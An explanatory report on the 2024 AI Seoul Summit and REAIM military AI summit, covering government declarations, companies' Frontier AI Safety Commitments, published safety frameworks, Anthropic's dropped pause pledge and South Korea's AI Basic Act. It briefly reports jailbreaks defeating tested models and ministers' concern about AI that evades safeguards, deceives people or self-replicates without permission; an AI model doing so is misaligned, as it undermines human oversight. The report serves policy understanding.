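# Seoul's 2024 AI summits and the city's own AI programmes

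## How Seoul came to host the May 2024 summit, and what governments signed there

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main subject was the safety of frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. It was the second summit in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Seoul hosted another international meeting, REAIM, on military AI in September 2024. South Korea's national government ran both meetings, while the city's own government, the Seoul Metropolitan Government, has separate AI programmes for startups and residents.

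### What Bletchley began

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the Bletchley meeting for 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration there. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop risk-based policies. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) call it the first major international declaration on AI safety with both American and Chinese signatures in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, their history of British AI regulation. Participants also decided to meet again every six months, first in South Korea and then in France, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

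Bletchley also led to the first AI safety institutes, in Britain and the United States. These are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the think tank CSIS, lists their jobs as basic research, guidance for industry and government, and testing models with their developers before release. The British institute published its first test results shortly before the Seoul meeting. It had examined five unnamed language models, and simple "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked on all of them. The British institute could test only what companies agreed to show it, a weakness that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that same month.

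The Bletchley summit's other lasting result was a panel of experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that was to write a report on the state of the science. The panel published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit.

### Who ran the summit, and what South Korea wanted from it

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology organised the ministers' meeting, and South Korea's foreign ministry organised a companion event. The city seems to have had no formal part. The British press releases, the CSIS briefing and a Japanese government record of the ministers' meeting all name national governments or ministries as hosts, and none mentions the Seoul Metropolitan Government. According to Smart City Korea's *AI SEOUL*, a conference called AI SEOUL 2024 took place at Seoul City Hall on 1 February, on the topic of AI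 in daily life and society. Despite the similar name, it was the city's own event and unrelated to the Bletchley series.

On 21 May the leaders met by video conference. Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, chaired the session, which was scheduled for 8.30 to 10 pm Seoul time, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. A few companies joined to report on their safety measures. The ministers met in person the next afternoon, for a little over three hours, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST). Lee Jong-ho, the South Korean science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired the meeting. They split the time between AI safety and what the programme called sustainability and resilience, which covered energy use, jobs and disinformation. The Korean newspaper compared KIST, where supercomputers came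 to South Korea, with Bletchley, which also has a place in the history of computing.

The foreign ministry's AI Global Forum ran all day on 22 May at the same site and with mostly the same people. It opened with a high-level roundtable in the morning, followed by afternoon expert sessions on subjects such as digital rights, which were streamed on YouTube. CSIS counts the forum as technically a second conference. South Korea used it to promote its wider agenda. Fourteen South Korean and foreign companies signed a business pledge at the forum, separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary undertakings that 16 companies accepted at the summit.

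That agenda put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, argued that free and open research would bring economic growth and help with problems such as climate change. Inclusivity meant that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn. Yoon tied this to South Korea's "Digital Bill of Rights" of September 2023, whose five principles already included safety and innovation. Part of the summit's new programme therefore came from South Korean domestic policy.

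Industry and prestige were also motives. South Korea wanted attention for low-power AI chips, and its science ministry counted a passage on them in the ministers' text as the country's own contribution. Lee spoke afterwards of "the leadership we secured by hosting the AI Seoul Summit", according to a Yonhap report carried by the Philippine News Agency, *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*.

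### Three texts

Governments adopted three non-binding documents. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces all three in full.

| Text | Date and level | Signatories | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals; compatible national rules; support for AI safety institutes |
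| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May, leaders | The same | Cooperation on AI safety science; ambition to form a network of institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | Two named severe risks; a plan for proposals on risk thresholds; sections on innovation and inclusivity |

The ten countries behind the Declaration were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten also signed the Ministerial Statement, as did 17 other countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China did not sign any of the summit's documents.

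The Declaration is the most general of the three. Its signatories promised to "actively include" a wide range of stakeholders and pointed to parallel work at the UN, the G7 and the OECD. The Statement of Intent is more practical. It lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building tests together, but it sets no deadline or budget.

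The Ministerial Statement has the most specific safety language. In paragraph 1.3, ministers recognised that a severe risk could arise if a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They cited existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

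Paragraph 1.4 is about AI that escapes human oversight. Ministers gave the examples of models that get round safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or replicate and adapt themselves without human permission. They referred here to a model's "capability or propensity", which covers what it tends to do as well as what it can do, whereas on weapons they mentioned only capability. They also acknowledged that they needed more evidence about highly autonomous systems. Twenty-seven governments signed this passage in May 2024, when many critics of the summit series thought such risks too speculative to discuss.

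It is doubtful that much negotiation took place at the ministers' sessions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments as main participants in those sessions, including China. Nine of the 27 signatories, among them Italy, Kenya and the Netherlands, are not on the list.

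### The thresholds that ministers planned

A risk threshold is a point fixed in advance beyond which a developer must do more to reduce the danger. In paragraph W3 of the Ministerial Statement, ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit in February 2025. The British government put this more strongly in its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

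Expert work followed. Between August and October 2024 researchers from the OECD and several institutes ran a public consultation and a survey, which Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported. They invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part, and asked for their views on 98 statements. The survey separated four kinds of threshold:

- Training compute thresholds depend on how much computation went into making a model.
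- Capability thresholds pair what a model can do with the safeguards that this calls for.
- Red lines mark capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
- Risk thresholds state a probability and severity of harm.

Respondents largely agreed that several kinds of threshold were necessary and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold and about the role of training compute, which is easy to measure but also easy to game and only a rough guide to danger.

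Risk thresholds are the closest to what the ministers had described, and the hardest to apply. The British institute and the OECD brought experts together to discuss them at the Paris summit, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, summarises the discussion. Participants had aviation in mind as a model. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier AI lacks the long accident record and single well-defined purpose of aircraft, so no one can yet estimate its risks in that way. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when engineers started to discuss thresholds for it. The post ends with open questions about measurement, coordination and what to do when a developer crosses a threshold.

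The governments do not appear to have produced any proposals. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the Paris statement shortly before the summit, found discussion of thresholds "entirely absent". The final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also omits it. The statement commends the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but does not take up the plan in W3. South Korea signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Schuett and colleagues published their survey in August 2025, six months after the ministers' target date for proposals. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues wrote in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds existed.

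The work was technically difficult, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Ministers had asked only for proposals to consider, so a draft with gaps would have been enough. The plan probably lost its sponsors. The French hosts made safety one topic among several, and no government had agreed to write the proposals.

### From the Statement of Intent to a working network

The Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration, fared better. On 21 November 2024, technical bodies from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described the launch as "affirming and building on" the Seoul text. The network's members differed slightly from the statement's signatories. Germany and Italy had signed but were not listed as separate members,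 though both belong to the EU, which was listed. Kenya joined the network despite having signed only the Ministerial Statement. CSIS traces the change in membership to a September announcement by the US secretaries of commerce and state.

South Korea joined as a founding member with an institute it had announced at the summit. Yoon told the other leaders that the country planned an institute as a "node" of the global network. After the ministers' session, Lee said it would be set up within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory headquartered in Daejeon, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*.

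In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain, which had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name, became coordinator. The UK government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes it to the network's "evolving priorities", focuses on trust and adoption, and uses the word "safety" only in the network's old title.

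Testing what models can do was central to the network from the start, so its new name does not prove that its work has changed. The network's output is better evidence of what it does. In July 2026 the same ten members gathered in Seoul, on the margins of the International Conference on Machine Learning, as they completed their first best-practice guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of the developer. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the question and how to keep settings and scoring comparable between tests. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a weak result reflects the model and not a poor test.

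This guidance is close to what the signatories had in mind in 2024, when they wrote of "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, and it came a little over two years later. It is narrower than the ministers' plan for thresholds. Testers who follow the guidance should get more comparable results, but governments still have no shared view of which results are too dangerous.

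### How people received the summit

Many observers had expected little. The leaders' session was virtual, the organisers called the event a "mini summit", and a full-scale meeting in France was already scheduled. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, declined to attend because an injury made flying difficult. Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead* took the shorter guest list as a sign of waning interest. CSIS conceded that attendance and press coverage had fallen, and saw some merit in the complaint that the added topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. But it judged the summit a success on balance, because more countries were founding safety institutes and the organisers had secured a signed text on cooperation between them.

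Critics of the texts had a good case. Computer Weekly found that the Seoul Declaration mainly repeated what governments had promised at Bletchley, with some additions on compatible rules and on including more stakeholders. A Guardian columnist who attended counted six agreements in under 24 hours, called them "toothless" and noted that officials had largely settled them before anyone arrived. Yet in The Guardian's *What we learned from the global AI summit in South Korea* (2024), the same writer concluded that "the success of the summit is that it happened", because a fixed date and a stage had given everyone a reason to sign. The network, which began as a loosely worded intention and later acquired members and meetings, supports that view. The thresholds count against it because they also began as a loosely worded intention but had only a deadline.

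The institutes received the warmest praise. Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called cooperation between them "a very practical outcome" in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024). Before the summit, Bello had asked for someone to coordinate them, a post the network filled only in December 2025. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, called South Korea an "important facilitator". Ramage works for the Korea Economic Institute of America, which is registered in Washington as an agent of a South Korean public body, so this praise carries less weight than Bello's.

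CSIS reports that the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as they had at Bletchley. China sent officials, academics and companies, and the British government stressed that it had taken part in person. But China did not join the Ministerial Statement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same day. Neither side gave a public reason in these accounts. China had signed at Bletchley and later signed in Paris, so a general refusal to join such texts does not explain its decision in Seoul.

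The most consistent complaint came from civil society groups, which objected to their lack of access. More than 100 organisations had called Bletchley "a missed opportunity" because it excluded workers and others affected by AI. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Computer Weekly that Seoul had "not necessarily" fixed this. Some groups attended, including the Future of Life Institute, but The Guardian's *Seoul summit showcases UK's progress on trying to make advanced AI safe* (2024) reported that no South Korean civil society group was present. That is hard to reconcile with the Declaration's promise of active inclusion and the host's choice of inclusivity as a theme. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, was more positive about the agenda, which gave more attention to known harms than Bletchley's had. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in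 the global AI summit circuit*, report that critics again complained about access at India's AI Impact Summit, which recorded 600,000 participants.

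## What AI companies promised in Seoul, and what they did afterwards

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to set their own risk thresholds, the day before ministers announced their plan for shared ones. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, emphasised the Chinese and Emirati signatories. Zhipu was the only Chinese party to any of the summit's main agreements.

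Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025): the American chipmaker Nvidia, the American startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

### The eight commitments

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. The framework sets out which risks the company will test for, which levels of risk it considers intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches them. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

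Five of the eight commitments come under the first outcome, managing risk. Commitment I is to assess risks across a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Commitment III is to explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards. These include security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Commitment V is to keep investing in the ability to do this work.

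Commitment II, the centre of the document, requires a company to name the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. The company must also check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close it is to doing so. It can define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but the company decides. The definitions at the end of the document include one firm condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

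Under Commitment IV, companies must set out the steps they will take if a model's risks reach a threshold, and may continue with the model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. The commitment makes no exception for what competitors do. But the company that wants to release the model also sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It could technically keep this promise by choosing a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

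Under the second outcome, accountability, companies make one commitment (VI), to follow the first five and assign people and money to them. The third outcome is transparency. Under commitment VII, companies report publicly on how they carry out the rest, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under commitment VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

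A clause in the preamble that later became important says that companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve because the science is still developing. When they do, "organisations will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

The companies did not agree to inspections or penalties. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio, who led the expert panel set up at Bletchley, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that the commitments "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, saw voluntary promises as a flexible way to win the industry's support, which it considered critical to governing frontier AI. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the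 public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety.

### Who published a framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a record of the companies' published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

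A company can also publish a framework that leaves out promises agreed in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes which elements each of the 12 frameworks contains. Three of those elements correspond to commitments II and IV.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
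| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the 20 signatories had all three in writing. That count is generous because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. It may also be too strict, since companies could base their thresholds on something other than capabilities. Neither South Korean company did well. METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework and did not count Samsung's as a frontier framework.

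The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, updates the record for some of the companies. Mistral and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, had still not published a framework 16 months after the deadline. The index does not cover the other four non-publishers. It also covers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two large Chinese developers that never signed the commitments.

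Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a "crucial responsibility" for safety when the company signed in Seoul, and in October 2025 endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. But the institute's reviewers thought that the company left safety to the Chinese authorities, and described this as "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced systems.

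Mistral came last of the nine companies in the index. It told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can download a model, adapt it and add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Both points are reasons to treat the grades with care, but neither explains Mistral's missing framework. Meta published one while it was releasing open models. A decision rule before release is also more useful for open-weight developers, because they cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

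Mistral does test its models. In October 2026 it announced Mistral Large 4, its largest model, and said that cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities would test it before the weights came out at the end of the month. Such testing is in the spirit of commitment I. Commitment II also requires companies to tell the public in advance what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

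### How much the frameworks promise

The most detailed study of the 12 published frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

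The criteria cover four dimensions. For each, the researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the 12 companies.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and modelling how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk and measurable signs of reaching it | 17% | 39% |
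| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards on use and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

The researchers concluded that the frameworks help companies plan more than they help outsiders hold the companies to account. Wording is much of the reason. Most companies wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who has the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. This falls short of the Seoul text's condition that people should be able to tell when a model has breached a threshold. It also counts against Garfinkel's prediction, because the public can compare the documents but can seldom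 use them to predict what a company will do or to establish afterwards whether it kept its word.

Stelling and colleagues themselves caution that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since the industries used for comparison have had decades of practice. The peer ceiling partly addresses this caveat. It was 54% overall, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, although having an internal auditor or a senior risk officer requires no new science.

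There are other reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution. SaferAI's own staff helped write the model of good risk management on which the criteria are based, so a low score partly measures how far a company is from SaferAI's ideal. The study also covers what companies wrote down, and their practice may be better or worse. Bengio's panel warned in a November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report that implementation "can be mixed" (reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, 2025).

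### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and other companies modelled their own frameworks on it. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. This is close to commitment IV, and in July 2026 Anthropic still listed the policy among the ways it was meeting the Seoul commitments.

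The promise allowed exceptions from the start. In the first version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was on course to cause a catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version had a much wider exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to October 2024, five months after Anthropic signed the Seoul text.

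Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI's research blog, describes the changes. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. It moved more demanding measures, such as protection against theft of model weights by state-level attackers, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not necessarily follow alone. In return, it promised to publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and to produce a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger and explaining its reasons for going ahead.

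Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do, so a company that stops alone may only fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Critics replied that the promise had been valuable because a company that broke it by releasing a model would face a scandal and perhaps regulators. A company that publishes a report admitting to high risk and then releases the model anyway probably would not. Some complained that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse the change. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened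 or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and spoke of a "moving goalpost".

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, were critical at first but became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They valued the Risk Reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that by its own logic it should press harder for regulation. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to lower their standards without becoming more open in return.

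That last worry seems the most serious. Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies measuring their risk against that of competitors. If each company's restraint depends on the others', the first to abandon it gives the rest a reason to do the same.

Read literally, the Seoul text allows the change. Its clause on evolving approaches covers all eight paragraphs, including the promise to stop, and Anthropic gave its reasons publicly. A stricter reading would let a company change its methods but not the promise itself. The British government's press release supports this reading, since it presented the promise not to develop or deploy as a firm agreement. The drafting favours the literal reading, though, which leaves commitment IV weak because a signatory can withdraw from it by publishing an explanation. Removing the promise from a policy is still different from breaking it,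 which would require a company to decide to go ahead with a model whose risks exceeded its threshold.

### From promises to law in South Korea

Some companies are now required to have safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give theirs to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million for violations.

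South Korea had no general AI law when it hosted the summit. An AI bill had cleared a subcommittee of the National Assembly in February 2023 but gone no further. It lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, a week after the ministers met. The next Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

Its safety duties, in Article 32, apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by the government's enforcement decree. Developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. This makes something like commitment I binding on developers of the largest systems. The article has no counterpart to commitments II and IV, so a developer need not name an intolerable level of risk or promise to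 stop at that level.

The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, if it ignores the order. When the Act took effect, the ministry planned a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

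## The September 2024 summit on military AI and its Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) on 9 and 10 September 2024, less than four months after the AI Seoul Summit. Like the May summit, it ended with a non-binding text, the Blueprint for Action, which 61 states endorsed.

### Why the Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Lethal autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. But armed forces also use AI to sift intelligence, plan operations and advise commanders. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM in 2023 to broaden the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, according to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action"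 Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary by Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore.

DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first summit to a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The government organised a conference on military AI as a whole. Its invitation to take part left autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora" and gave REAIM the "broader topic of the military applications of AI" (Government of the Netherlands, 2022).

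REAIM also includes a wider range of participants than most arms control talks. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society came to the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). There, 57 states agreed on a Call to Action. According to GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), they included the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The Netherlands then set up a Global Commission of experts to develop the ideas further.

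### Two days in Seoul

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the second summit, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. To prepare, they held five regional consultations between February and June, four in Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and Chile and one online, according to a South Korean government release distributed by Public (2024). The summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials, as Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

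The South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) describes the programme. Three plenary sessions covered the effects of military AI on peace and security, its responsible use and its future governance, and 47 smaller sessions went into more detail. On the second day the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, chaired a roundtable for representatives of more than 90 states, where the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, gave the keynote speech. The closing session followed immediately and endorsed the Blueprint.

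South Korean companies meanwhile held an exhibition in the lobby of the Lotte Hotel Seoul. The ministry said this was partly to let them "promote their products and technologies". As in May, South Korea combined rule-making with support for its own industry, but this time the rules were about the industry it was promoting.

### What the Blueprint contains

The REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) has 20 paragraphs in three parts, which match the three plenary sessions.

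The first part of the Blueprint (paragraphs 1 to 6) is about peace and security. It lists greater precision, better protection of civilians and help with verifying arms control agreements among the benefits of AI. The risks include biased data, misuse, arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. Paragraph 4 identifies five uses that "deserve particular policy attention": AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

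In paragraph 5, the endorsing states stress the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to states or terrorist groups. They also call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" makes this fairly broad, since it covers work done before a decision, such as analysing signs of an incoming attack. But the states did not define control or involvement, and the sentence does not rule out AI assistance at any stage. The headline of an AFP report in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates the Blueprint, which prohibits nothing.

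The second part (paragraphs 7 to 12) sets out principles for responsible use. AI applications must comply with international law. Humans remain responsible and accountable for the applications' effects and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. Personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. The main passage on human involvement is paragraph 9(e). This involvement must be "appropriate" and include "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". Each government can decide for itself what is appropriate.

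Paragraph 11 encourages states to develop legal reviews. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. RSIS points out that few countries have the capacity to do this, and that AI is harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a distinct object. Paragraph 12 states that efforts on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, which offers some reassurance to armed forces and their suppliers.

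The third part (paragraphs 13 to 20), on future governance, covers shared understanding of the technology, help for developing countries, data, and how REAIM fits with other initiatives, including the talks on autonomous weapons.

The Blueprint bans no weapon or practice, and it has no deadline, no budget and no body to check compliance. Endorsers "commit" three times, to further discussions, to cooperation on capacity-building and to continued dialogue. Elsewhere they use the weaker verbs "affirm", "recognise", "stress" and "encourage".

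Even so, the Blueprint was more specific than the REAIM Call to Action (2023), which does not contain the words "weapon" or "nuclear" and does not mention legal reviews. The Call's signatories admitted that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" the consequences of military AI, and they mostly invited one another to learn more. On data, though, the earlier text was firmer. In 2023 states affirmed that data for military AI should be collected, used and deleted in line with the law, and that adequate safeguards should exist from the design phase. In Seoul they only acknowledged a need for "further discussions" on the subject. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that "now we are getting more towards action", which is fair for nuclear weapons and legal reviews but not for data.

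### Who endorsed it, and why China did not

The Blueprint's 61 endorsers included the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine. Lee reported for Reuters, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, that about 30 governments that had sent representatives, including China, did not endorse it. India and Israel also declined, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024).

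China's refusal drew the most attention because China had backed the 2023 text. The Chinese government gave no reason. The day after the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed principles the delegation had presented, such as prudence, "AI for good" and multilateralism, and said other parties had received them well. The transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), does not mention the decision not to endorse. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) accused Reuters and others of hyping the matter. It also quoted the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, who had urged the major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and avoid an arms race, and little in his remarks or the principles Mao listed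 conflicts with the Blueprint.

Outsiders have offered several explanations for China's position. Republic World reported that Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described China as wary of agreements it did not help to design. The Canadian foundation suggested that China did not want to slow its own military AI while competing with the United States, and that it prefers UN-led frameworks to those it sees as dominated by the West. The nuclear sentence may be another reason. Before the summit, the White House had said that China refused to commit to keeping nuclear decisions in human hands, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

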